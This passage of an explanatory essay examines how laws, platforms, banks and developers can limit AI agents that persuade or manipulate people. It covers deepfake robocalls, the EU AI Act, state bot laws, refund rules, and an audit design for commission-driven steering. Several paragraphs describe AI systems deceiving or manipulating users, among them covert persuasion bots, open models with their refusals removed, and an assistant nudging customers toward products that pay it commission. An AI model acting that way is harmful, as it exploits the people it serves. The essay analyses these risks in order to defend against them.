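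In the best-known case, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged prerecorded calls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025. His fine was for displaying a false caller ID, so an AI agent that used its real number and argued honestly would not have broken the same rule.

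People have weaker protection against texts. In 2021, the Supreme Court adopted a narrow definition of automatic dialling equipment, so a campaign that texts numbers from a voter list usually needs no consent under the federal law. The main limits are the carriers' own rules and the recipient's right to reply "stop". Requiring consent would protect people from unwanted persuasion, but it would also put newcomers at a disadvantage, because incumbents already have lists of supporters who have agreed to hear from them.

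Social media platforms can remove accounts and see patterns that no single user can, but their detectors can also flag real people by mistake. Suppose one account in 1,000 is a covert persuasion bot, and a detector catches 90% of these bots while wrongly flagging 1% of real people. Among 100 million accounts, it would catch 90,000 bots and wrongly flag about a million people. Platforms therefore look for further evidence, such as many accounts controlled from one place. Such evidence is more useful against a network that posts in bulk than against a single account that works slowly through private messages.

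### Laws on disclosure and manipulation

Most laws that reach the conversation itself require the operator to reveal that the agent is a machine. Others ban certain forms of influence.

| Law and starting date | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (February 2025) | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
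| California bot law (July 2019) | No hidden bots that deceive people to win a sale or a vote | $2,500 per violation |
| Utah law on mental health chatbots (May 2025) | Advertisements need labels, and users' messages can't be used to target them | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine chatbot law (September 2025) | Businesses can't mislead customers into thinking a chatbot is human | Penalties for unfair trade practices |
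| New York companion law (November 2025) | Users get a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human | $15,000 a day |
| Texas AI law (January 2026) | No AI designed to incite self-harm, violence or crime | $200,000 per violation |

The disclosure rules are weak, at least for typed political conversations, where an "AI" label made no difference to persuasion. Showing people the agent's instructions helped, but none of the disclosure laws in the table requires operators to reveal them.

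California's law is also narrowly worded. It applies only if someone uses a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity, intending both to deceive them about the content of the message and to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot doesn't violate the law. The law covers automated accounts on websites, apps and social networks, so it probably doesn't reach a campaign's text messages. State officials can enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition, but there has been little visible enforcement since 2019.

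Article 5 of the EU's AI Act addresses manipulation much more directly. It covers companies that supply or use AI in the EU, including foreign ones. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

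That last condition excludes many cases. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals could add up to large harm to society. If an assistant steers a million people to an insurance policy that costs each of them £40 a year more than the best alternative, together they lose £40 million a year. The Article also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could try to add up the losses. But the Act's preamble says that ordinary lawful advertising should not in itself count as manipulation, and the company would surely cite it.

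A large maximum fine also deters only if enforcement is likely. Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion makes €50 million from a manipulative sales agent. The largest possible fine is €140 million, so manipulation is still profitable on average if the chance of a full fine is below about 36%. No fine under Article 5 seems to have attracted much public attention so far.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Even a well-designed state law is therefore risky to rely on as the only protection.

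### Taking away the payoff

Undoing a sale may be easier than policing the conversation that led to it. British and European customers can usually cancel a purchase made online or by phone within 14 days, but this helps only those who use the right. Making a sale binding only once the customer confirms it should work better, because it gives time to reconsider even to people who would not have paused on their own. EU law allows member states to require such confirmation, in writing, for phone sales.

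Banks can do something similar for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. As a result, honest customers face delays and awkward questions when they buy a car or a house. But unlike a warning or label, the rule protects even someone who believed everything the agent said.

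Voters have no such remedy. They cannot take back a vote after discovering that an agent misled them, and no democracy should want a regulator deciding which votes were properly persuaded. In elections, institutions have to rely on safeguards that apply before people vote.

### Three operators who are hard to stop

Once a developer releases an open model, it cannot control how private operators use it. They can remove the model's refusals, ignore usage bans and, as the British experiments suggest, train a small model to persuade about as well as an older commercial one. Testing new models for persuasion does not restrict the open models already released.

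But an operator that runs a private model can still be identified through the rest of its business. A British double-glazing firm with an open model on its own server still needs phone numbers, a registered company and a way to take payments. Consent rules, consumer law and bank refunds protect people from that firm just as they would if it rented Claude. People are much more exposed when the operator also hides its identity, especially if they find its website without going through a platform and pay in cryptocurrency.

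If a foreign operator depends on a model from another country, the model's developer can be the best-placed defender. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included influence operations, scams and a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. The operators ranged from criminals to state propaganda institutions. The report can't show how many of them moved to another model after losing their accounts.

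Domestic networks can still block some foreign callers. In August 2025, the Federal Communications Commission removed more than 1,200 phone providers from its database of approved companies for failing to meet robocall rules, and other networks then had to refuse their calls. Banks also have a chance to stop foreign fraudsters, who need a way to collect money, but not a foreign government that only wants to change opinions. If that government uses an open model and a few convincing accounts, platforms can detect it only from how the accounts behave, and a person in a private chat may have no help.

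The third operator, a company that persuades people through its own popular assistant, breaks no law. It already has the model and a way to reach users, who know they are talking to AI. If it discloses that it earns commissions, makes only true claims and recommends decent products, Article 5 probably doesn't apply and it satisfies disclosure rules. The eBook experiment suggests that a "Sponsored" label wouldn't change many people's choices.

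Companies set limits for themselves. OpenAI refuses political advertisements in ChatGPT, and under its *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, it considers the context of a conversation when deciding whether an advertisement is suitable. According to Bernard, the company also says it designs its models not to hide relevant facts to nudge users. These promises are useful, but a company can change them if its revenue is lower than it hoped.

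Regulators could check such promises by using test accounts to ask an assistant the same question many times, with a product that pays commission in half the trials and doesn't in the other half. If the assistant recommended the product 40% of the time when it paid and 20% when it didn't, about 84 conversations of each kind would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a gap between 30% and 25% would take about 1,300 of each. The regulator would need the company's cooperation to switch commissions on and off, or at least its records of who pays. Test accounts would also miss steering aimed at particular kinds of people. The audit would still be inexpensive, and individual customers could not do it themselves.

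Utah's law on mental health chatbots sets a precedent for going beyond disclosure, because it bars companies from using what a distressed person writes to choose which products to advertise. People confide many of the same things to general assistants. Where no such law applies, a company can recommend the product that serves its own interests, truthfully and with proper labelling, and the customer still has to find the better offer herself.
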